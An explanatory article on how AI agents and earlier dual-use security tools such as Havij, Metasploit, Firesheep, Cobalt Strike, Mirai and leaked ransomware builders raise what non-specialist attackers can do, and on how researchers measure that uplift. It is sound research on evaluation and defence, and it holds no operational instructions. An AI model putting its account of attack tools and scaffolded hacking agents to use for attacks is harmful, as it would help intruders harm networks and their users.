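# How AI and Other Dual-Use Tools Change What Non-Specialist Attackers Can Do

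## Uplift, dual-use tools and non-specialist attackers

A dual-use tool has both legitimate and harmful uses. The usual example in computer security is software that network owners use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks, and that thieves can use to exploit those weaknesses. Such software has been publicly available since the 1990s and lets untrained people carry out attacks that once needed a specialist. General-purpose AI models now do some of the same work, in computing and in other fields such as biology.

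SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites, shows how a tool can help non-specialist attackers. A carelessly written site can let a visitor's input reach its database as an instruction, and the database may then return private data. Jeff Forristal wrote the first public discussion of the technique in 1998, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). The attack is slow by hand because each attempt might return one piece of information, so the attacker has to repeat it until nothing is left to take, as the security researcher Troy Hunt explains in Motherboard's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away*. Havij, a Windows program with a point-and-click interface, automated this repetition. Its makers offered it as a tool for penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Hunt, in *Hacking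 is child's play*, describes a Havij video tutorial whose presenter sounded about 15 and clearly had little idea what a SQL database was or how the program worked.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's results beyond what they could already achieve by other available means. An AI model that could only run SQL injection would give very little uplift to somebody who already had Havij, but a great deal to somebody with only a textbook.

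Researchers usually measure uplift against a baseline of ordinary internet access. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied the planning of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They define uplift as the gain from a model over public tools alone, and they gave their comparison group a conventional search engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research backed by 29 governments, also gives internet access as its example of a baseline.

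Public tools keep improving, though. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or modify it outside its developer's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Researchers who compare a new closed model with a search engine therefore credit it with help that an open-weight model may already give. They would credit it with much less if they compared it with the open-weight model instead. The search-engine comparison is the right one for measuring how far AI in general has changed what attackers can do, but measuring what one more release adds requires the open-weight comparison.

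Researchers use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the term. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between versions of a model, with no human performance involved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines it as an AI system's ability to do complex research faster and with less human expertise. A figure labelled "uplift" may therefore contain no comparison between people with the tool and people without it.

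### Difference and ratio

Suppose a person succeeds with probability $p_0$ without the tool and $p_1$ with it. Researchers report uplift as the difference, $p_1 - p_0$, in percentage points, or as the ratio, $p_1 / p_0$. These measures can diverge widely, as two hypothetical attacks show.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
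| Easier attack | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 50 |
| Harder attack | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 9 |

Measured by the difference, the easier attack is the greater worry. This measure is more useful to a company that loses about the same sum in every break-in, because multiplying the difference by the number of attempts gives the number of extra losses. The harder attack is far worse when measured by the ratio. If people make the same number of attempts as before, an event that used to happen about once in ten years now happens about once a year, and plans for hospitals or police forces based on the old rate no longer fit.

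Severity can settle which increase matters more. If one success at the harder attack does a hundred times the damage of one success at the easier attack, its 9 extra successes do 18 times as much damage as the other's 50. But a ratio alone can also alarm people needlessly, because a rise from one in a billion to ten in a billion is also tenfold. It is safest to give the starting and finishing rates, so that readers can work out both the ratio and the difference. These rates still leave out the number of attempts, which may rise once people hear that the attack has become easier.

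Published results mix differences and ratios. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports novices' gain in completing the easiest task as a difference of 18 percentage points and their gain in speed as a ratio of 2.2. Neither result is firm.

### What a tool supplies

A tool can supply knowledge of which attacks exist and which would suit a given target. It can supply ready-made code, such as an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in software. It can also help when something fails, or carry out the task itself.

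Havij supplied code and carried out the task, so its user needed to learn nothing from it and was stuck when it failed. Such users are usually called "script kiddies", a derogatory security term for people who attack with other people's programs without understanding them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, point out that script kiddies could not exploit even known flaws until a more skilled programmer had prepared the code.

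A chatbot explains, writes code on request and interprets error messages, but the person still has to run the code and describe any problems clearly enough to get a useful answer. An AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human oversight, takes over much of that work. It can read the error message itself and try again.

The software around a model turns it into an agent. This agent framework, which *SIA* (2026) calls a "scaffold" or "harness", includes the standing instructions to the model, the code that passes its requests to other programs, and the code that extracts its final answer. The choice of framework can change what a model achieves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside testers have reportedly used scaffolding to get stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had found.

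The gap between advice and execution is wider in a laboratory, because somebody still has to handle the equipment. Chan and colleagues therefore want future studies to measure separately how much a tool helps with information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A tool might help a lot with information and hardly at all with handling the equipment, and a single score would hide that difference.

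### Novices and experts, ability and speed

The same tool also helps some people more than others. An expert who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points, which multiplies the success rate by 1.25. A novice has more room to improve but may be unable to use the tool. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They expect states and similarly equipped groups to gain less in relative terms. But a small improvement may matter more for these groups, since they have the staff and equipment to act on it.

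Some evidence from hacking is consistent with this. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookites* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition, and found sizeable gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. This was not a controlled experiment, so the teams using AI agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

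The definition of a novice also matters. For biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree, but they set no minimum for nuclear scenarios. "Novice uplift" can therefore be measured in rather different groups of people across two studies, or even across two parts of one study.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. SQL injection had plenty of throughput uplift. According to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary*, IBM was seeing 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day about a year later. The article quotes an explanation that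 attackers were running automated tools against any vulnerable site they could find. Existing attackers could have produced this 120-fold rise on their own. Many new attackers may have joined them, but that can't be determined from the number of events.

### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, and exploits a flaw to make it run. The attacker then installs something that preserves access, sets up a channel for controlling the compromised machine, and finally carries out the goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems. Attacks outside computing also have chains, which include obtaining materials and making something physical.

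Because an attack succeeds only if every stage does, a tool can be excellent at one stage and make almost no difference to the outcome. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of six stages and a 1% chance at the seventh. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all seven is $0.9^6 \times 0.01$, or about 0.5%. A tool that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this to about 0.6%. A tool that raises the hard stage from 1% to 50% brings it to about 27%.

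Real attackers can retry a failed step or find a way around it, so the multiplication is only a rough guide. It is still the reason Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers face serious hurdles. They ask how far AI could reduce the time, effort and knowledge each stage requires, or make the stage easier to repeat across many targets.

### Kinds of evidence

A randomised controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, so that they can attribute a difference in results to it. The result applies only to the people, task and model version tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state these details in the finding itself, along with the comparison group and the period, and say that any wider claim needs more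 evidence. Trials can also go wrong, for example when people in the comparison group secretly use AI.

A study's design affects what its uplift figure measures. Gupta and colleagues had one group write attack plans without a model on one day and revise them with a model on the next. They call the improvement "revisionist uplift", as distinct from "generative uplift", where people have the model from the start. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so the revisionist figure also includes any improvement that a second day's work alone would have produced.

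Rare successes are harder to measure. Suppose a trial tests the harder attack in the table above, with true success rates of 0.1% and 1%, on 75 people in each group. There is about a 44% chance that nobody in either group succeeds, in which case the researchers would see no effect even though the real one is tenfold. A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" in a small trial is therefore weak evidence of no uplift, particularly for the attacks that people fear most. Law and ethics further limit what researchers can test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, and that some studies went out of date quickly as models improved.

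Because of such difficulties, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage of a procedure and describing how people use the AI, instead of any hypothesis tests. These methods are good for finding out where novices get stuck, but estimating how many more people would succeed requires a comparison of success rates, and the larger trial is still better for that.

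Tests of models alone are much cheaper. Researchers test a model on exam questions, hacking puzzles or a simulated network and record what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute compares models' performance on security tasks with the time human experts need to complete them. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

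Such a test has no baseline for a human user, so it does not measure uplift. For chatbots, there is a wide gap between the test result and what a novice could achieve, since a novice may fail to get out of a chatbot what an expert tester can. The gap is narrower for agents. Sperisen and colleagues gave an AI agent hacking puzzles with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, and a novice able to install it could presumably have done much the same. But the puzzles had no defenders watching for an intruder, so they cannot show how the same novice would fare against a guarded network. Test scores can also be too high if the answers were in the model's training data, or too low if the testers used a poor framework.

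Incident records cover real attackers and real targets, which experiments lack. Google's Threat Intelligence Group catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and this let Rodriguez and colleagues see which stages of an attack people sought help with. The records miss attackers who run open-weight models on private machines, because they leave no trace with any AI company. A rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection.

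The greater difficulty is that a record of an AI-assisted attack doesn't show what the attacker could have done without AI. To identify uplift, an investigator also needs some evidence of the attacker's earlier skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that some people who steal data and credentials would be unlikely to have launched their attacks without AI. That judgment is only as reliable as the evidence of what those people could do before.

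## Security tools released to the public since 1995

Havij is one of many programs that let other people run attacks developed by specialists. Such programs usually develop in several steps. A specialist works out an attack by hand and writes a script that repeats it. The script's user still has to know which targets it suits and what its output means. Somebody then builds an interface for entering the target and reading the result, and documentation replaces the explanations a colleague would have given. After that, volunteers or a company have to keep the program up to date, because an exploit can stop working when the software it attacks changes.

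### SATAN and Back Orifice

In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, a free scanner that checked the computers on a network for known weaknesses. An administrator doing this by hand had to know the weaknesses and how to test for each one. A SATAN user entered the targets in a form, read the results in tables, and could open a tutorial on any weakness the scanner found.

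When Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the network scanner SATAN in 1995, critics feared that intruders would use it to find easy targets across the internet. The US Department of Justice threatened action, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. But SATAN only searched for weaknesses, so an intruder still had to know how to exploit them. The number of intruders who used it is hard to estimate, because a scan looks much the same whether an administrator or an intruder runs it. Defenders also adopted the method. A successor called SAINT appeared in 1998, and the payment card industry now approves companies to run such scans.

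The hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice in August 1998. It covered a later part of the attack chain, letting one person control another's Windows computer over a network. The operator used a graphical interface to send commands to a small, unobtrusive program running on that computer. Operators no longer needed to know how to write remote-control software, but they still had to get the program onto the victim's machine.

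Back Orifice did less to help pranksters and thieves spy on home computers than its publicity led people to fear, because a similar Swedish program called NetBus had already been in wide circulation for months. The harm done with NetBus is also better documented. In 1999 somebody used it to plant child abuse images on a law scholar's work computer. The scholar lost his post, and a court did not clear him until 2004. Antivirus companies treated both programs as malware. In 1999 Back Orifice's developers released a new version with its source code, so a capable user could alter the program until a scanner no longer recognised it.

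### Metasploit

Before HD Moore started Metasploit in 2003, someone who found an exploit online often had to read the code, adapt it and work out what it would do to the target. Metasploit put exploits into a common format and separated them from payloads, the code that runs after an exploit succeeds. Users could then choose an exploit and a payload that other people had written.

Metasploit is small compared with the public supply of exploit code. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, counted 2,628 exploits in Metasploit and 46,991 in the public archive Exploit-DB. They matched the Metasploit modules to 971 of the more than 330,000 entries then in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. For a non-specialist, Metasploit has the advantage that its exploits are more uniform and better designed than those in Exploit-DB.

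Some people feared that Metasploit would let attackers pick an exploit from a menu instead of learning how to break in. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) counts an exploit as "weaponized" if it appears in Metasploit or one of two similar frameworks. According to Kenna Security's *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, the chance that attackers exploit a flaw is 3.7% in general and 37.1% once a weaponized exploit exists. The people who write modules choose flaws that are already useful to attackers, so the tenfold difference can't be attributed to Metasploit. Defenders still have a good reason to patch flaws with weaponized exploits first, and they can run the same modules to check that a patch has worked.

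Specialists use Metasploit too. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer told The Daily Swig in *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) that Turla, a sophisticated hacking group, used it for two years to first break into networks. If the attempt failed, defenders found only traces of a program that anyone could have run. Turla gained anonymity from Metasploit but had little need for the skill it supplies, since the group could presumably have built its own tool.

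### Firesheep

Firesheep exploited a weakness in how websites kept users logged in. When someone logs in, the site sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each later request. Anyone who copies the cookie can act as that user without the password. In 2010 many large sites encrypted only the login page, so another computer on the same open wireless network, such as a café's, could copy the cookie from later requests.

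Specialists had known about this kind of eavesdropping for years. Dug Song's dSniff, a set of programs last updated in 2000, could already collect passwords and show which pages people on a network were visiting, but it ran on Unix-like systems and suited people who understood network traffic. In October 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, an extension for the Firefox browser on Windows and Mac computers. It listed the people nearby whose accounts it could enter, and the user could open an account by double-clicking, without knowing what a cookie was. Firesheep therefore greatly increased what an ordinary café customer could do, while adding almost nothing to a network specialist's abilities.

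Butler meant it as a demonstration of the risk. The fear was that many people would use it to enter strangers' accounts, and commentators warned that doing so could break wiretapping laws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first declined to block the extension. It reserved its blocklist for spyware and for add-ons that accidentally created security holes, and it reasoned that attack tools can have legitimate uses in testing. A similar program for Android phones followed. No one knows how many accounts people hijacked, partly because a request with a stolen cookie can look the same as one from the account's owner.

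A website's owner could protect every user from Firesheep at once by encrypting the whole visit, which made the tool useless against that site. Facebook offered this as an option in January 2011 and Twitter in March, and both later made it the default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, updated its browser extension HTTPS Everywhere in November 2010 to give more protection against Firesheep. A web standard published in 2012 let a site make browsers refuse unencrypted connections to it.

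Firesheep was only one cause of this change. Google had made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep. Across the web as a whole, encrypted browsing overtook unencrypted only around 2018, after a further campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and browser developers. Firesheep most plausibly sped up the change at a few large companies that already knew how to make it. It publicly embarrassed them over a problem they could fix on their own servers. Most flaws are harder to deal with, because the vendor has to write a patch and thousands of organisations then have to install it.

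### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial product released in 2012, simulates an intruder who already has access to a network. A tester can control several compromised machines from one graphical console and move on to others. The user doesn't have to write or maintain the control software, but still needs a way into the network and some idea of what to look for.

Criminals got hold of the product, as people worry they will with tools like this, and shared cracked copies, which ran without a valid licence and were often older versions. Microsoft reports that attackers used a cracked copy in 2021 against Ireland's Health Service Executive and had hijacked more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. Microsoft also reports that attackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over about two years.

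In 2020, the research company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware. Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441 of them and Metasploit on 1,122, together about a quarter, according to *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Some of these servers may have belonged to legitimate testers. Recorded Future says that elite state groups, ransomware crews and common criminals all use such tools to cut costs. The server counts therefore show how popular the tools are but don't measure how much they add to an attacker's abilities.

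### The debate over release

Security researchers have argued for years over whether to publish such tools. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) presents the supporters' case that publication trains defenders, gives penetration testers up-to-date software and brings new people into an understaffed field. Some supporters also believe that a working exploit makes a flaw seem more real and so encourages patching. Critics reply that testers could get their tools through restricted channels, and that patches can be written and installed without publishing a working attack.

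The main argument against releasing security tools is that it saves attackers the work of developing their own. *Malware gangs love open source* (2020) also attributes to critics the point that release can help attackers hide, because an intrusion with a common testing tool may look like a legitimate test. Supporters answer that attackers already trade exploits in private, so restricting publication mainly deprives defenders. This answer is much stronger for well-connected attackers than for novices, because a criminal group with money and contacts may lose little if a public exploit disappears. SoS-VO's *Publishing Exploits Early Doesn't Encourage Patching or Help Defense, Data Shows* lists hackers who could not have written the code themselves among those who benefit from publication, and these people may have no private supplier.

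Supporters can also point out that defenders can learn to recognise a public tool. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns published exploits into rules for spotting the same attack in a computer's logs. Of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, 37 had a published detection rule of the relevant kind. For 33 of these, exploit code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. Defenders could have used the code to write rules during that gap, but attackers could also have run it.

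### Does public exploit code increase attacks?

When exploit code for a flaw is published, it often appears soon after the flaw becomes public. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. The median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits came much later. Akhoundali and colleagues found that the median delay on the code-sharing site GitHub fell from 6 days in 2023 and 2024 to 1 day in 2025.

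The code also tends to appear before the first recorded attack. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, a study by the Cyentia Institute commissioned by the security company Kenna Security, followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers went on to exploit. It reports that exploit code was available for more than half of them by the time they entered the CVE list, and that the first recorded exploitation was usually the last event in the sequence. Most of these attacks stayed rare. For three-quarters of the flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected exploitation, and the figure reached one in 100 for only about 6% of the flaws.

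That order of events would be expected if the code helped attackers, but also if attackers and people who wrote exploit code were drawn to the same flaws. The next study in the series, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, tried to separate these explanations. It covered almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and combined patching records from nearly 500 organisations with detections of attacks, including data from the security company Fortinet.

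Exploited flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Some flaws, including many that allow SQL injection, can be exploited without special code, which could distort the comparison. When the comparison included only flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote machine, the gap widened to nearly 30 times. However, only about a third of the exploited flaws had any known public exploit code, so attackers often managed without it. The link between public code and exploitation was also weak across software makers. Adobe's products had the largest share of flaws exploited by attackers, while Drupal's had the largest share with public exploit code.

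The 15-fold figure measures the correlation between published exploit code and attacks. The effect of publishing the code is probably smaller, because an easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both more attackers and more people who write exploit code. Researchers may also have written some of the code because they were studying attacks that had already begun.

The study's other main finding is that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before a patch. The analysts said they had ruled out every other explanation, but they counted time from the day of the patch, so a late patch can make attacks seem to come earlier. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, exploit code for both appears on day 10, and attacks on both begin on day 100. One vendor issues a patch on day 0 and the other on day 60. Attacks on the first flaw begin 100 days after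 its patch, and attacks on the second begin only 40 days after. The second flaw, whose exploit code appeared before its patch, seems to have been attacked 60 days earlier, although attacks on both began on the same day. Slow patching by vendors could account for some of the 98 days.

The same problem affects the study's test of whether publishing exploit code early encourages patching. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code came before the patch, against 53 days for the others. They can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, so a late patch would slow them down even if the published code made them hurry. The test measured how fast organisations installed fixes, so it also can't show whether a public exploit made a vendor write a fix sooner, as Firesheep may have done.

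The analysts dealt more convincingly with another possibility, that published code might help defenders detect attacks without causing more of them. They had raised this caveat when the previous volume came out (TMCnet, 2020). In the later study, detection signatures arrived more slowly when code came before a patch, and less than 0.2% of recorded attack activity fell on the first day that a signature was in use. If the signatures had merely revealed large-scale attacks already under way, detections should have surged that day.

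Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after exploit code is published avoids some of the difficulties, because the flaw's popularity stays roughly constant. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* found that detections of attacks rose fivefold after the code was released. But half of the exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's announcement, so the announcement could account for much of the rise. Announcements alone can have large effects. Earlier research by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

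However, disclosing more flaws does not always lead to more attacks. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large companies that had early access to an AI model for finding flaws in their own and open-source software. These companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to the number at other large companies outside China. Publishing a flaw that the vendor has found and can fix seems much less risky than publishing a working attack on an unpatched flaw.

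Poor records make all these comparisons harder. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date on record was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. In their first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. A study that used those dates would have found attacks beginning on the day the code was published. Kenna's detections from security sensors are better evidence of attacks, although sensors miss attacks they have no signature for.

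Together, the studies make it likely that public code increases attacks, especially when no patch exists. None gives a trustworthy figure for the increase. Like IBM's counts of SQL injection, they can't separate newcomers from existing attackers.

### Which attackers reuse public tools

Intezer's 2020 mapping comes closer to identifying who uses these tools. Its researchers compiled open-source attack tools in many configurations to see what patterns of machine code each could leave behind, as Litvak explains in *The OST map*. They then searched a database of millions of malware samples for those patterns. According to The Daily Swig, they checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' existing reports. *Malware gangs love open source* gives a total of 129.

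Attackers at all three of Litvak's skill levels reused the tools. The most popular were libraries that run code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. The least skilled attackers copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. Groups at the middle level, mainly criminal, understood the tools and adapted them. The most sophisticated attackers, often working for governments, combined public tools with their own or made subtle use of whole frameworks. Litvak suggested that criminal groups have a particular reason to rely on public tools because they have fewer resources than a state.

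The lowest level is direct evidence that people used attack code they could not have written, though without it they might have bought or copied another tool. The map also depends on what the researchers selected. They chose leading projects, which attackers were more likely to have adopted, and relied on groups that security companies had already studied, so minor offenders whom nobody investigated would be missing.

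The same research also helped defenders. By searching for one memory library, Intezer found tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no antivirus product had detected. Litvak remained undecided about releasing security tools to the public because there was no hard data on the benefits. He was most doubtful about full remote-control packages, which supply nearly everything an intruder needs once inside.

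### The campaign against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a package of that kind, but its owner, Fortra, which bought it in 2020, could act against people who ran it without a licence. In March 2023 a US federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to disrupt servers that criminals were using with cracked copies. The case rested partly on copyright. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a change from the company's earlier operations, which targeted the control servers of a particular malware family. The partners now had to find illegal copies of a legitimate product wherever they were running.

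Police joined the effort in June 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus. Investigators notified service providers in 27 countries of 690 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies, and the providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it observed had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains, according to ITPro. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that attackers' "dwell time" in the United States had fallen to less than a week. Fortra credited this largely to automation, which helped the partners identify copies and notify hosting companies to take them down faster.

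These figures come from the vendor and count only visible copies of one product. The drop is large enough that the campaign probably made cracked copies harder to keep running. It is less clear whether it also reduced attacks, since criminals could hide their copies better or switch tools. In October 2025 The Hacker News reported that a growing number of attackers, some with ties to Russian ransomware gangs, were using AdaptixC2, an open-source framework for penetration testing. Anyone can run AdaptixC2 for free, so its developers can't do what Fortra did and pursue criminals for using unlicensed copies.

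## Leaked attack code and attacks sold as a service

Fortra could go to court over cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, but much attack code has no owner who would sue. Thieves post stolen code online, and criminals sometimes post their own. Other criminals keep their code private and sell attacks to customers, who only have to name a target and pay.

### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, was a program for building a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices under one person's control. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which send a website or an internet connection so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Mirai spread among cameras, video recorders and home routers by having each infected device search the internet for others and try common default passwords on them. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours, according to *Understanding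 the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues.

On 30 September 2016, soon after a record attack on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, one of Mirai's creators posted its source code on HackForums, a large hacking forum. Once anyone could download the code, having a copy was much weaker evidence of involvement. Collier, Thomas and colleagues write in *Booting the Booters* that the creator apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having it.

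Antonakakis and colleagues tracked copies of Mirai until February 2017. They examined more than 1,000 samples of the malware to find the servers that sent commands to infected devices, and sorted these servers into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure with one another. They couldn't tie each group to a separate operator, but many people were probably running Mirai. Researchers at the network company Akamai posed as an infected device and recorded commands for 15,194 attacks.

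By mid-October two newer botnets had overtaken the original. One attacked Dyn, a company that directed visitors to many large websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many people on 21 October. The attackers had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline, and one person, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty to taking part. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker for hire, ran the other botnet and used it against the Liberian phone company Lonestar on behalf of a rival firm. His version also exploited a flaw in home routers, and in November it cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The total number of devices infected with Mirai briefly reached 600,000 that month.

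Neither case is strong evidence about complete beginners, because Kaye was a professional and, according to US prosecutors, the young defendant had been running botnets before the code came out. A Mirai user still had to set up control servers and gather devices. Operators also competed for the same devices, since Mirai removed rival malware from each device it infected. The number of operators could therefore grow much faster than the total traffic they could send.

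### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit. It let an attacker run code on a Windows computer over a network without the user doing anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017 along with other stolen NSA tools. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

In May the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between unpatched computers. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A researcher accidentally limited the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. Once the address was registered, the program shut down when it checked. The American and British governments blamed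 North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, and the same governments blamed Russia's military. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks using stolen passwords, EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit. A White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion.

States were therefore behind the two most destructive uses of the leak, and they already had capable programmers. The leak saved them the effort of finding such a flaw and writing a reliable exploit for it. Before WannaCry appeared, some criminals had also begun using EternalBlue to spread software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Novices probably gained most when volunteers added a version of EternalBlue to Metasploit's menu of exploits in May, but there is little record of what they did with it.

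### The Babuk and LockBit leaks

Ransomware gangs have lost control of their tools in much the same way. Babuk's builder leaked in June 2021, and in September somebody claiming to be a member of the gang posted the ransomware's source code on a Russian-language forum. A builder for LockBit's ransomware appeared online in September 2022, and the gang blamed a disgruntled developer.

A builder produces a working copy of the ransomware with the user's own ransom note and encryption keys, so the user doesn't need to program. Source code is more useful to programmers, who can adapt it. The known users of each leak roughly fit this difference. Within days of the Babuk builder's leak, someone, apparently a small-time offender, was using it to demand about $210 from each victim, whereas the gang had asked for hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Babuk's source code attracted more capable groups.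 In 2023 the security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families that had used it to attack VMware servers, several of them run by established gangs.

Both kinds of user got the leaked LockBit builder. An existing gang called Bl00dy was using it within about a week of the leak. In August 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that 312 of the 396 LockBit samples it had collected came from the leaked builder. Many still had the default settings, and the ransom notes in 77 samples did not mention LockBit, which suggests that people outside the LockBit gang had made them. These counts don't show how many attackers there were, since one person can make dozens of samples. A skilled attacker in a hurry would also leave the default settings in place.

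A ransomware builder supplies only the last stage of an attack. Its user still has to get into a company's network and reach the files that matter, and for most novices this is much harder than encrypting them.

### Ransomware as a service

Ransomware-as-a-service gangs divide these stages among different people. The developers write and update the ransomware. They also run the websites where victims negotiate and pay, and where the gang publishes data stolen from victims who refuse to pay. Affiliates break into companies, install the ransomware and keep most of the ransom. LockBit usually took 20%.

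An affiliate who can't break in can buy access from somebody else. In November 2026, police from nine countries, working with Europol, took down three malware networks that supplied such access. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes their products as remote-control programs, loaders that install other malware, and "infostealers" that collect passwords and other data from infected computers. An affiliate with a working password may not need an exploit.

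Records that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) seized from LockBit in February 2024 suggest that more than half of the gang's affiliates made no money from its ransomware, despite having a good tool and the gang's support. Of 194 affiliates, 119 had begun negotiating with a victim, and only 80 seemed ever to have received a ransom. Many of the others had paid to join. The records don't show how skilled the affiliates were, and some may have joined too recently to have earned anything.

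*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that LockBit was back online a week after the seizure. Its business did not fully recover. In May 2024 the NCA reported that 69 affiliates remained and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Affiliates can join another gang, though, so a fall in one gang's attacks may overstate the fall in ransomware as a whole.

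### Booters

Booters, also called stressers, require much less of their customers. These websites sell denial-of-service attacks, often on the pretence that customers are testing their own servers. The customer enters the victim's address and chooses a type of attack. Collier and colleagues give $10 to $20 as a typical monthly price.

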